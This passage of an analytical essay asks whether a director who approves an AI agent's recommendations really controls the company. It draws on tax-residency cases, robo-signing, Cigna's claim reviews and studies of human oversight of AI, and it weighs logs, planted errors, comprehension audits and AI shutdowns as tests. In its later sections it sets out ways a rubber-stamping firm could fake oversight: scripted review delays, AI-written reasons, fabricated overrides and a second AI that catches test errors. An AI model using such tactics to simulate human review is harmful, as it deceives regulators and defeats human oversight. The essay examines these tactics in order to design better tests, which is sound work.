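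Employers' replies suggest that self-assessment mattered. Of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right. One employer that used such tools elsewhere said it had chosen not to use them for New York jobs to comply with the law. Another had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

Some employers also had a reason to hide audits they had already paid for. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, and a ratio below 0.8 can lead American regulators to suspect discrimination. The city does not prohibit a low ratio, but publishing one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer under other laws. Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, 377 were above 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fell below 0.8, and that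 some clients had declined to post audits of tools the law covered.

The study could not include notices that employers emailed to applicants, and it took place only a few months after enforcement began. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

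The following figures come from a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city agency reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency had received two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, staff directed only three correctly.

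The missed problems look like a failure of enforcement. If the companies had posted their audits, as the blog states, the agency had the documents and overlooked defects in them. It did not need to discover who was using a tool or how much weight a manager gave to its score. The misdirected calls are also an enforcement failure, which a phone script could fix.

The definition caused a different failure, because two employers using the same tool can have different duties depending on how much weight each says it gives the result. Even an energetic agency would find that claim hard to disprove. Both failures probably kept the number of complaints low, since the complaint line worked badly and a rejected applicant could not tell whether the employer owed her a notice. Missing audits cannot be attributed to one failure or the other, because a covered employer that ignores the law and an employer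 outside its scope both publish nothing.

The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which included better handling of complaints, staff training, written procedures and more proactive reviews. These would improve enforcement without changing the definition. Wright and colleagues propose changing the definition to cover any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer claims to use it. An inspector could then establish that the law covers both Firm A and Firm B by looking at the software. Under the present definition, the inspector would have to ask Firm A's director how much the ranking had influenced her.

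## How courts and investigators have looked behind signatures

Courts have often had to decide whether the person who signed for a company also made its decisions. Many of these cases concern tax, because in Britain, Australia and some other countries a company's tax can depend on where it is really managed. The test comes from *De Beers v Howe*, a 1906 British case, which held that a company resides where its "central management and control actually abides". If a director in a tax haven signs everything but somebody in Sydney makes the decisions, the company may therefore owe tax in Australia.

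In such cases, as with Firm B, the papers show a director's approval, and the tax office argues that approving was all he did.

### The bank that signed in Amsterdam

The Court of Appeal's *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), better known as *Wood v Holden*, concerned the sale of Birthdays, a British chain of card shops. Its main owners, Ron and Gail Wood, expected a large tax bill, and the accountants Price Waterhouse designed a way to avoid it. In July 1996 an offshore company belonging to the family's trusts sold just under half the business to a Dutch company, Eulalia, for £23.7 million. In October Eulalia sold the stake to the chain's eventual buyer for £30.8 million. The plan worked only if Eulalia was resident outside Britain.

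Eulalia's sole managing director was a trust company in the Dutch banking group ABN AMRO. According to the documents, the trust company decided to buy the shares and later to sell them, and its staff signed in Amsterdam. The British tax office argued that the trust company had merely done what Price Waterhouse, acting for Mr Wood, told it to do.

The tax tribunal found considerable evidence for the tax office's case. Price Waterhouse had drafted the purchase agreement, and the signed version differed only in a registration number and some names and addresses. Nothing in the files suggested that the trust company had asked why the price was £23.7 million. The tribunal accepted that there were strong reasons to agree to the October sale, so that to a large extent "the decision made itself". But it held that signing papers without some minimum of information did not amount to a decision.

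Other evidence supported the Woods. During the October sale, Price Waterhouse reported to the trust company twice in writing and recommended the offer. Two of the trust company's representatives confirmed that they agreed with the drafts before it signed. The Dutch tax authority had told its British counterpart that the trust company managed Eulalia.

A High Court judge overturned the tribunal's ruling, and the Court of Appeal agreed with him. Lord Justice Chadwick distinguished an outsider who proposes, advises and influences from one who dictates. Nobody had shown that Price Waterhouse dictated anything, and he thought a major bank unlikely to take orders from a client's advisers. The trust company's limited knowledge of the price did not matter, because an ill-informed decision is still a decision, even if it exposes the director to a claim for breach of duty. Another appeal judge stressed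 that the trust company had the right and the power to refuse.

*Wood v Holden* sets a lower bar than *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, where directors who prepared poorly breached their duty. Under the reasoning in *Wood v Holden*, those directors had still made a decision. But the High Court judge accepted that the result would be hard to defend if directors signed "mindlessly, without even thinking what the documents are", and Firm B's director falls below that minimum.

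The Woods had to prove that Eulalia was not resident in Britain, and they supplied most of the evidence. The Court of Appeal said that in tax cases the authority knows only what the taxpayer or others have disclosed, perhaps after using its investigative powers. Once the Woods had produced their documents and witnesses, the tax office needed evidence to contradict them and had none. The trust company's witness could no longer remember the events. The tribunal believed him, and said it would have been sceptical of anyone who claimed to recall details after seven years. The final ruling came nine and a half years after the first signatures, with about £12.3 million of tax in dispute.

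Murray argued in *Degree of Influence* that the court had decided the case wrongly and that companies should not treat its facts as a guide to how much outside influence is safe.

### The letters from Neuchâtel

Ten years later, in *Bywater Investments Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016), the High Court of Australia ruled against four companies from Britain, the Bahamas and Samoa that had made profits on Australian shares. Three claimed that a director, Peter Borgas, ran them from Neuchâtel in Switzerland, and the fourth, Hua Wang Bank, that its directors ran it from Samoa. The Australian tax office believed that Vanda Gould, an accountant in Sydney, ran all four.

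The paperwork strongly favoured the companies in *Hua Wang Bank Berhad v Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2014). The trial judgment notes that a letter signed by Borgas supported almost every transaction by his three companies. Borgas swore that he took advice from Gould, stockbrokers and others but always made the final decision himself. Firm A's director could truthfully give the same evidence about her AI agent. The judge agreed that the letters, taken alone, made it look as though Borgas was deciding, but concluded that both the letters and the testimony were false.

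Part of the evidence against Borgas came from tracing payments. One of his companies had funded debit cards for Gould and his wife, as well as the Oxford studies of a clergyman whom Gould supported. If Borgas owned the company, as he claimed, he was spending his own money on Gould's interests. Borgas also testified that he did not think Vita Life Sciences, a company Gould strongly supported, was worth investing in, yet he had signed letters authorising 16 transfers to it totalling $6,065,000.

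The tax office also obtained Cayman Islands ownership records for two companies at the top of the chain. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Hua Wang Bank Berhad v Commissioner of Taxation (No 7)* (2013), the tax office's case was largely circumstantial until February 2012. The Cayman tax authority then agreed to let it use documents handed over the year before under a treaty, which indicated that Gould owned and controlled both companies. On the last business day before the trial, a Cayman court set aside the release of the documents, and the Cayman authority asked for them back. The Australian judge admitted them after nearly four days of argument.

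Some of the most revealing evidence was in letters Borgas had written carelessly. He usually wrote as a director, on the company's letterhead, but sometimes he used the letterhead of Anglore, his own firm, which supplied directors to other people's companies. In one such letter, from March 2001, he told an accountant in London that he had signed an agreement in accordance with "our mutual client's instructions" and admitted that he had rather "lost the plot".

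The companies argued on appeal that they were resident wherever their boards met, even if the boards rubber-stamped Gould's decisions. The High Court of Australia disagreed, holding that a board that acts as "a puppet or cypher" for an outsider does not control the company. It read *Wood v Holden* narrowly, partly because Eulalia existed for one deal while these companies had traded for years. The court would not follow the English case if it meant that directors could carry out instructions without considering the company's interests and still be in control.

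Hua Wang Bank also argued that its business was so simple, and each transaction so plainly in its interest, that its directors did not need to think explicitly about any of them. The court called this "untenable" because the bank faced many important decisions and Gould had made all of them. Firm B's director might make the same argument about 200 sound recommendations.

The companies also warned that a test based on what directors were thinking would cause uncertainty and more litigation. The court thought this was exaggerated. It saw little doubt about the difference between a board that makes independent judgments and one that rubber-stamps, although it conceded that hard cases might arise. The difference may well have been clear by the time the court ruled, but establishing it had taken 23 days of hearings, a tax treaty and years of bank records. The profits went back to 2001, the tax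 office issued its assessments in 2010, and the final ruling came in November 2016. *Corporate tax residency after Bywater Investments* (2017) puts the tax at stake at only about $14 million, but cites press reports that the ruling would help with related audits worth more than $300 million.

### Directors who checked only the law

The directors in *HMRC v Development Securities plc & others* (2020) did more than Borgas. In 2004 a British property group arranged for new companies in Jersey to buy assets from it for more than they were worth, as part of a plan to obtain a tax advantage. The plan required the companies to be resident in Jersey at the time, and their minutes recorded that the directors met there, considered the purchases and approved them.

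The first tribunal accepted that the directors had carefully checked that the purchases were lawful. But it found that they had treated the decision to buy as already made by the parent company, and held that the companies were resident in Britain. The Upper Tribunal reversed this decision, but the Court of Appeal restored it in December 2020, 16 years after the purchases. Two of the three appeal judges relied on narrow grounds, so the case is less useful as a general guide than its result suggests.

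A company could easily copy this arrangement with an AI agent. The company's director might check that every recommendation was legal and within budget, but never ask whether it was a good idea. Many companies would call this human oversight, and the approval log would look the same as Firm A's.

### Testing an AI adviser

The cases suggest that a director is taking advice, rather than following dictation, if she considers a proposal on its merits and would refuse one she thought bad for the company. The High Court of Australia drew on an earlier case, *Esquire Nominees*, in which directors on Norfolk Island had followed a tax scheme devised by accountants on the mainland. The judge in that case concluded that the directors still controlled their company because they would have refused an instruction they thought improper or inadvisable.

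Firm A and Firm B would not face the residence question in the United States, which taxes companies formed there as domestic wherever their managers work. But suppose both had formed in Jersey, with directors who lived there, and their AI agent ran on computers in London. Firm A's director considers each recommendation and could refuse it, so she is taking advice and her company is resident in Jersey.

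Firm B's director considers nothing, so on the Australian approach he has given up his power to decide, and the English judge's remark about mindless signing supports the same conclusion. In *Bywater*, the court could then turn to Gould, who lived in Sydney and had made the decisions there, but Firm B has nobody like him. Its software might run in London today and in Dublin tomorrow, and it would be strange if the company's residence moved too. A court might instead look for the person who gave the software its goals. In Firm B that is the director, so a court could treat him as being in control again because of instructions he wrote when he installed the system.

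The word "dictation" also describes Firm B poorly. Gould owned the companies through the Cayman chain and could replace Borgas, who provided directors for a living and had good reason to obey. An AI agent has no comparable power over Firm B's director, who owns the company and can switch the system off. The High Court of Australia did hold that an outsider can take over a board's functions without legal power over the board, but it had in mind a person who had done so. None of these courts had to consider a director who, like Firm B's, had given up his role without any other person assuming it.

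### Whether software can be a shadow director

British company law can also reach outsiders who control a board. Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as a person whose "directions or instructions" a company's directors are accustomed to follow. A shadow director owes the company the general duties of a director, as far as they can apply. One act of obedience is not enough, because "accustomed" implies a pattern, but Firm B's 200 approvals a month would be a very clear one.

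Under the section, a person does not become a shadow director merely because directors act on advice he gives in a professional capacity. A tax accountant or solicitor whose client always follows her advice is therefore not a shadow director, as long as she only advises.

Other advisers have less protection. TaxationWeb's *company residence central management and control* cites the Court of Appeal's holding in *Deverell* that "directions or instructions" can include non-professional advice, and asks whether *Wood v Holden* implicitly overturned it. The two decisions seem compatible, because *Wood v Holden* concerned whether a board had made its own decision, while *Deverell* concerned who else should answer for what a board did. An adviser could be influential enough to be a shadow director even though the board still decided for itself.

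An AI agent almost certainly cannot be a shadow director, because section 251 applies only to a "person". In British statutes, that word covers a human being or, under the Interpretation Act 1978, a body of persons such as a company or partnership, and software is neither.

The software supplier is a legal person, but it would probably not be a shadow director of Firm B. It may know nothing about kitchen goods, and the recommendations come from Firm B's own data and goals. Someone who secretly adjusted the system to steer Firm B would be much more likely to count as one, because the directions would then be their own.

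The rule could also treat the same software differently depending on whether it acts through a legal entity. Suppose an AI agent managed a Delaware AIC that regularly told a British company's directors what to do. The AIC could be a shadow director because it would be a body corporate. If the British company instead used the same AI agent directly and followed the same recommendations, it would have no shadow director.

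### Ten thousand signatures a month

Tax cases usually concern a few large decisions. American mortgage lenders created a problem closer to Firm B's when they had one person approve thousands of documents. In about half the states, a lender needs a court's permission to seize a home. It usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by an employee who claims personal knowledge of the loan.

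Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage, signed up to 10,000 such documents a month, or about one every minute of the working day. In June 2010 Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer defending a Maine homeowner as a volunteer, questioned him under oath. Stephan's answers showed that he lacked the personal knowledge he had sworn to. He did not inspect the loan papers attached to his affidavits, and he did not sign in front of a notary, although the notary's stamp indicated he had.

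Cox needed only ordinary court procedure to question the other side's witness, not a tax treaty or a prosecutor's powers, and he got his answer within months. In September the judge withdrew the ruling against the homeowner, and GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states. Attorneys general from all 50 states began a joint investigation into what had become known as "robo-signing". In February 2012 five large mortgage companies reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states.

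Federal bank regulators reviewed about 2,800 foreclosure files and reported in 2011 that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. In many cases, a careful employee would have signed an affidavit for the same debt. Stephan's affidavits were false mainly because they claimed that he knew the facts, as the law required. Cox could therefore catch Stephan in a false statement, but Firm B's director makes no such claim in his company's filings.

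### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system called PxDx checked each test or procedure against the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. The system passed mismatches to a doctor, who could refuse them in batches. Cigna issued the refusals as medical decisions by a doctor.

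The reporters relied on internal company records and former employees. One former Cigna doctor told them it took about ten seconds to process 50 cases. Cigna rejected the report. It said the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 cases add up to 100 hours of work, which is far too little to read the patients' files. But a doctor who spent a minute checking that the rule was right for a batch of 50 cases, then refused them all together, would also average 1.2 seconds per case. That minute might be enough if the only question was whether Cigna covered a certain test for a certain diagnosis, but checking the rule could not show whether a particular patient needed the test, however long the doctor spent on it.

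Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue, including claims that Cigna had let an algorithm make decisions that its insurance plans reserved for a medical director. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the 1.2-second figure was correct or that any doctor had failed to review a case. Patients whose claims survive this stage can demand the company's records and question its doctors under oath. Until then, the public evidence came mainly from people who chose to speak to journalists.

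### The shopping app that allegedly ran on people

A company can also conceal humans behind software. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the start-up Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate's app offered to buy goods from any online shop with one tap, and Saniger told investors that AI completed the purchases. He raised more than $40 million. The prosecutors allege in the indictment that the automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in a call centre in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. The prosecutors must prove these allegations.

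Nate's customers could not easily have discovered this from their orders. A shop receives the same name, address and card number whether a person or a program fills in the form, and the customer receives the same parcel. The suppliers of Firm A and Firm B have the reverse problem, because they cannot easily tell from an order whether a program made a decision attributed to a person.

Nate's alleged secret was hard to keep because the company, like Presto Automation, had to pay the people doing the work, and any of them could talk. The news site The Information reported in 2022 that people were handling many of Nate's transactions, and the charges came almost three years later.

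### When there is no second person

Investigators in these cases nearly always had another human to examine. Price Waterhouse kept its own files on the Woods' sale, Borgas wrote to an accountant about their mutual client, Stephan answered Cox's questions, and former Cigna doctors described their work. The lack of records in *Wood v Holden* was also informative, because the tribunal expected two firms discussing a price of £23.7 million to have written something down.

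In Firm B, the director is the only human witness. Nobody at another firm sent him the recommendations or received a careless reply from him. An investigator could ask the AI agent why it recommended a supplier, but it would generate a new answer, which might not match what produced the recommendation months earlier. The agent cannot testify under oath or be charged with perjury, and it has no former colleagues who might contradict it.

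The record of the AI agent's part may therefore consist entirely of logs. These could preserve details that human witnesses forget. The trust company's employee had forgotten the Woods' sale after seven years, while an intact log would still show the exact recommendation and when it was approved. But someone has to keep the log and protect it from changes, and in Firm B that is the director's job.

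## Whether logs and tests could tell the two apart

An investigator of Firm B would have no second person to question and would have to rely on records that software produces or on tests of the director. She could demand the approval log, the time he spent on each decision, his override rate and his written reasons. She could also plant errors among the recommendations, question him about past decisions, or make him run the company for a while without the AI.

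### What a log can show

Suppose both firms log when each recommendation arrived, when the director opened it, and when and why the director approved it. Each firm's software records the times, and its director types the reasons.

The most obvious difference is time. If Firm A's director spends three minutes on each recommendation, her log shows ten hours of review a month. Firm B's director can click "approve" 200 times in just over three minutes. A very short time can rule out individual study, as with the 1.2 seconds per case reported at Cigna. Longer times are much weaker evidence that the director studied each recommendation, because the log also counts time when she isn't reading. A simple script could also open each recommendation, wait two to four minutes and approve it.

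Overrides can also distinguish the firms, although random refusals would look the same. A changed recommendation is more informative than a refusal because an investigator can ask about the new figure, such as how Firm A's director arrived at 320 pans when cutting an order from 500. But the software could also invent a few such changes for Firm B.

Faking written reasons used to take effort, but Firm B's director can now have the AI agent write 200 plausible ones in his own style. Reasons help an investigator mainly when they include a fact from outside the software. If Firm A's director writes that she phoned a supplier on Tuesday and learned of a delay, the supplier can confirm the call. Firm B's director could phone suppliers too, but then he would be doing some of the work himself.

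Tamper-evident storage guards against a company rewriting its log after an investigation begins. In a common design, each entry contains a short code computed from the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks the codes that follow. A company that holds the only copy of the log could recompute them all, so it must regularly deposit the latest code with an outsider. An investigator can then check whether anyone has altered the earlier entries. This check can't detect an entry that was false when it was written, and Firm B has no need to alter its log, which accurately records 200 approvals.

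An approval log may not even establish that the director gave the approval. It shows only that somebody or something used his account, and an AI agent with his password could approve its own recommendations. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in the protocols that connect and identify AI agents, which can establish that an agent had technical authorisation to act but not what legal authority it acted under.

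The AI supplier may be a better source of records than the company. If the system runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can record times that the director cannot edit. But those records would still include the script's artificial pauses, and a company could avoid creating supplier records by running a freely available model on its own machine. Delaware's draft would make the participating company keep the records, so the party under examination would hold them.

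### How well people review software's advice

To interpret any of these records, an authority needs to know how often attentive reviewers catch errors. If they rarely do, Firm A's log will look much like Firm B's.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills and other documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. People tend to defer to automated advice (automation bias), and when they override it they often make the decision worse. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations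 to release defendants, which led to more detention.

One exception was Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where one evaluation found that child-welfare staff overrode many of their system's errors. Green was asking whether oversight improves decisions, not whether a human makes them. A judge who wrongly detains someone against the software's advice has still made the decision, so an override can be good evidence of human control even when it is a bad decision.

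Experiments on people working with AI gave similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experimental studies. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone. Together they did better than the stronger one alone when that was the human, and worse when it was the AI.

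Most of those studies used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes the language models behind most AI agents. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the figures may contain errors. The experiments also varied widely and included many ways for people and AI to work together besides approval.

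If the pattern held for the two firms, and the software was better at pricing than either director, Firm A might earn less than Firm B over time because Firm A's director would sometimes overrule good advice. An inspector could not then treat good results as a sign of human review.

### How often people approve what AI agents propose

Programming provides some of the best data on how people behave outside experiments. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was designed to ask its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

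A director with the same habits would refuse six of 200 small requests but 78 of 200 plans, so an override rate means little unless an authority knows what kind of proposal the company counted. People may look more carefully when choosing a direction than when permitting a single step, but rejecting a plan may also just be an easy way to ask for changes.

A count of approvals also omits any actions that people have set the software to take without approval. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without an approval request. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off.

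People who approve an AI agent's actions automatically may still be watching it. Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changed with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

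So the group that approved more automatically also intervened more, although these averages do not show that the same individuals did both. Anthropic suggests that new users check each step beforehand and have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the settings as they got to know the product.

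Interruptions are also imperfect evidence of supervision. About a third of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among companies and developers who built their own software on Anthropic's models, some form of human oversight accompanied 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

### When the volume of work grows

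*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company's reviewers as AI increased their workload. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half.

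The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These figures suggest rubber-stamping, but the share of changes the company later reversed did not rise. The silent approvals may have been careful, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people missed. Reversals also don't reflect some defects and slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. An investigator could not determine from the log alone which explanation was right.

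The same study contains evidence that reviewers were not simply neglecting AI's work. After the announcement, changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, and the longer review times they measured include waiting as well as reading.

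Reporting only the share of code changes that were reviewed can also hide a drop in how much reviewers comment. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. For changes with no detectable AI use, the share that another person reviewed stayed at about 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of their earlier rate, and to 36% for changes where AI use was detectable. Some of this drop may reflect larger volumes of code rather than less careful reading.

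### Planting errors

A log contains only the errors that the AI makes, but an inspector who plants errors knows how many there are and where to find them. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener should press a button to flag it. The software then shows that the weapon was a test image and records a hit or a miss. Because the weapon isn't real, a miss harms nobody.

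An inspector could also add five bad recommendations to the 200 each firm receives every month, such as a price far below cost or an order for 5,000 saucepans instead of 500. If an attentive reviewer spots each one with probability 0.6, independently of the others, she has about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of missing all five, whereas a director who approves everything unread will always miss them all.

If the inspector initially thought the two kinds of director equally likely, five misses would make her about 99% sure that this director had read nothing. Unlike the calculation from a month without overrides, this one does not depend on how often the AI makes mistakes. Random refusals would not help Firm B's director much. If he refused 1% of recommendations without reading them, he would have only about a 5% chance of catching any of the five planted errors.

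However, the result depends heavily on the 0.6. In 2026, Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to let software approve commands by default. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, though not for what. Firm A's director spends her own money and receives only about ten recommendations each working day, so she would probably do better than they did. The table compares several directors.

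| Director | Chance of catching each planted error | Chance of missing all 5 | Chance of missing all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything attentively | 60% | 1% | Almost zero |
| Matches Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 48% | 5% |
| Reads one recommendation in five attentively | 12% | 53% | 8% |
| Reads nothing | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With five planted errors, a director who did only as well as the testers would look exactly like Firm B's director almost half the time. Planting 20 errors would make the two directors easier to tell apart, but one in every 11 recommendations would then be false.

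Planting errors may also change how carefully people look. In a 2005 experiment with simulated baggage, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Five planted errors would raise the share of flawed recommendations in a very good system from 0.1% to about 2.5%. The director might then catch more errors than she normally would, which is useful for safety but makes the test a less accurate measure of her usual attention.

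### What planted errors cost and what they miss

A missed test image in an airport needs no further action, but an approved order for 5,000 saucepans will reach the supplier unless somebody stops it. The inspector must therefore be able to add recommendations to the company's system and block them after approval. An airport's operator controls its own screening machines, but Firm B's software is controlled by the director, so the inspector would need his cooperation, his supplier's help or a legal power to intervene. Her test recommendations would also have to be plainly wrong. A director who approved a price below cost might not have missed anything, because it can be a sensible way to clear old stock.

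Reviewers also learn what to look for. If the errors always arrive in March or always involve an extra zero, Firm B's director can read carefully only in March or search only for extra zeros. An inspector can vary the timing and type of error, but that takes more work and more knowledge of the business.

The method suits companies that make many small decisions. If a holding company makes only three large decisions a year, testers would have to spread five planted errors over several years to keep them a small share of the total. A fake merger proposal might also run up large legal and banking fees before anyone revealed that it was a test.

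A more basic difficulty is that the test can show that a company has a working check, but not that the check is human. Firm B's director could install a second AI to check the first. In Anthropic's study, the automatic checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands used to test people. Software that did as well on business errors would catch at least one of five almost every time. Firm B would then pass more reliably than Firm A, even though Firm B's director still read nothing.

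The planted-error test measures a human's attention, not who sets the company's direction. Firm A's director could spot all five planted errors and still approve the inflated advertising budget that the AI agent had designed to be just acceptable to her.

### Asking the director to explain

A second AI is harder to bring into a conversation. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for laboratories where AI does much of the research and programming. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it might fail. They may use software to find and display documents, but not to analyse them or generate answers.

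The auditors are supposed to test what people understood when they approved the work, so participants must say when an answer depends on something they learned later. The auditors can follow up on answers that sound rehearsed. If they find a serious gap, the laboratory must pause releases that depend on the work until it fixes the problem.

An inspector could adapt this for the two firms by choosing some of last month's decisions and asking why the director approved them. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random checks it takes to find a problem. If people cannot explain 25% of their work, 17 checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one such case. If they cannot explain 5%, it takes 90 checks to have the same chance. Firm B's director can explain only what he has read afterwards, so one well-chosen question might be enough to find a decision he cannot explain.

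The test would be less fair to a director who studies only the 20 recommendations about suppliers and advertising. Two random questions would have a 99% chance of including at least one about a recommendation he had not read. The inspector would still have to decide whether the director should know the reasons for minor changes, such as a 20-cent increase in the price of a spatula.

Firm A's director could also fail, because she may not remember one decision out of 200. The witness in *Wood v Holden* had forgotten a far larger one. The inspector could ask sooner and let her consult her notes, but Firm B's director could then bring notes that his AI agent wrote.

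Short notice is a weaker safeguard in a small company than in a large laboratory. At three minutes each, Firm B's director could read a month's recommendations in ten hours, perhaps overnight. Drawing questions from a full year would raise that to 120 hours, but Firm A's director would also remember less. And a director who read every recommendation just after approving it could answer every question correctly without having influenced any of the recommendations.

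The main cost of comprehension audits is skilled labour. Auditors need about as much expertise as the people they question, access to internal records, and independence from the company. Even if an inspector could check each company in one day, checking 1% of Delaware's two million companies each year would take 20,000 working days, or about 90 full-time inspectors. Nobody has yet piloted the method in a laboratory, so its error rate is unknown.

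### Switching the AI off

An inspector could also order a company to work without its AI for two weeks. American bank regulators have long given banks similar advice about people, recommending that employees in sensitive posts be made to take two consecutive weeks away each year, partly because some frauds are discovered when somebody else has to do the work.

Firm A's director knows her suppliers and margins, so she could probably keep the shop going, though more slowly. Firm B's director might pass the test in the first month but fail it after three years, once his veto had weakened.

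The test measures whether a director can review decisions, not whether he reviewed last month's. An experienced shopkeeper could pass after approving everything unread, while someone who read carefully but had never set a price herself might fail. Directors who read AI advice may still lose the skills they need to pass. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which using AI to learn a new programming library impaired developers' understanding and their ability to read and debug code.

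Some companies would fail the test for reasons unrelated to control. The engineer who owns the gold-trading firm could not make its trades by hand, although he wrote every rule. A retailer might also be unable to operate without its warehouse software, even though that software makes no important decisions.

During a suspension, the company may lose sales and miss deliveries, and customers may not return. The inspector would have to make sure that the director did not consult another AI on his phone. An authority could probably justify a suspension only if it already had a strong reason for suspicion.

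### What could go into a filing

Using its log, a company could easily state in its annual report that its director received 2,400 recommendations, spent a median of three minutes on each and overrode 31. But if the form rewarded long review times, Firm B's director would know how to set his script. When a count becomes a target, it stops measuring what it was meant to measure, and He and colleagues make a similar point about the software company's output target.

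Test results could also fit on a form, for example as "The director caught three of five planted errors." An independent tester could sign the result, much as an auditor signs an opinion on a company's accounts. The tester would have to do the testing before the company filed the form.

| Evidence | What a filing could contain | What still needs an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Times, approvals and overrides | Annual totals | Comparing them with the supplier's records |
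| Written reasons | A statement that the company keeps them | Reading them and checking outside facts |
| Tamper-evident log | The latest code | Comparing it with the full log |
| Planted errors | The number planted and caught | Designing, inserting and blocking them |
| Questions about past decisions | A grade | Choosing the decisions and judging the answers |
| Suspension of the AI | Whether the company kept operating | Making sure that no AI was in use |

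## Rules that do not depend on who decided

A supplier who sues Firm A or Firm B for the price of 500 saucepans must prove that the firm ordered them, but need not prove that its director thought about the order. Legislators could take the same approach to AI-run companies and write rules that work the same way for both firms, instead of trying to define the boundary between human-supervised and AI-directed decisions.

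### Who answers for the AI's acts

The simplest such rule treats whatever a company's AI does as the company's own act. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal took this approach to Air Canada, whose website chatbot had misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal made the airline pay. To apply the rule, a court only has to establish that the message or order came from the company's system.

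A company can sometimes avoid responsibility for a human employee's act by showing that it was outside the employee's job. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, would not allow this defense for the AI-run companies they propose. If an AI system acted with the company's credentials, the act would count as the company's, even if the system was not supposed to do it.

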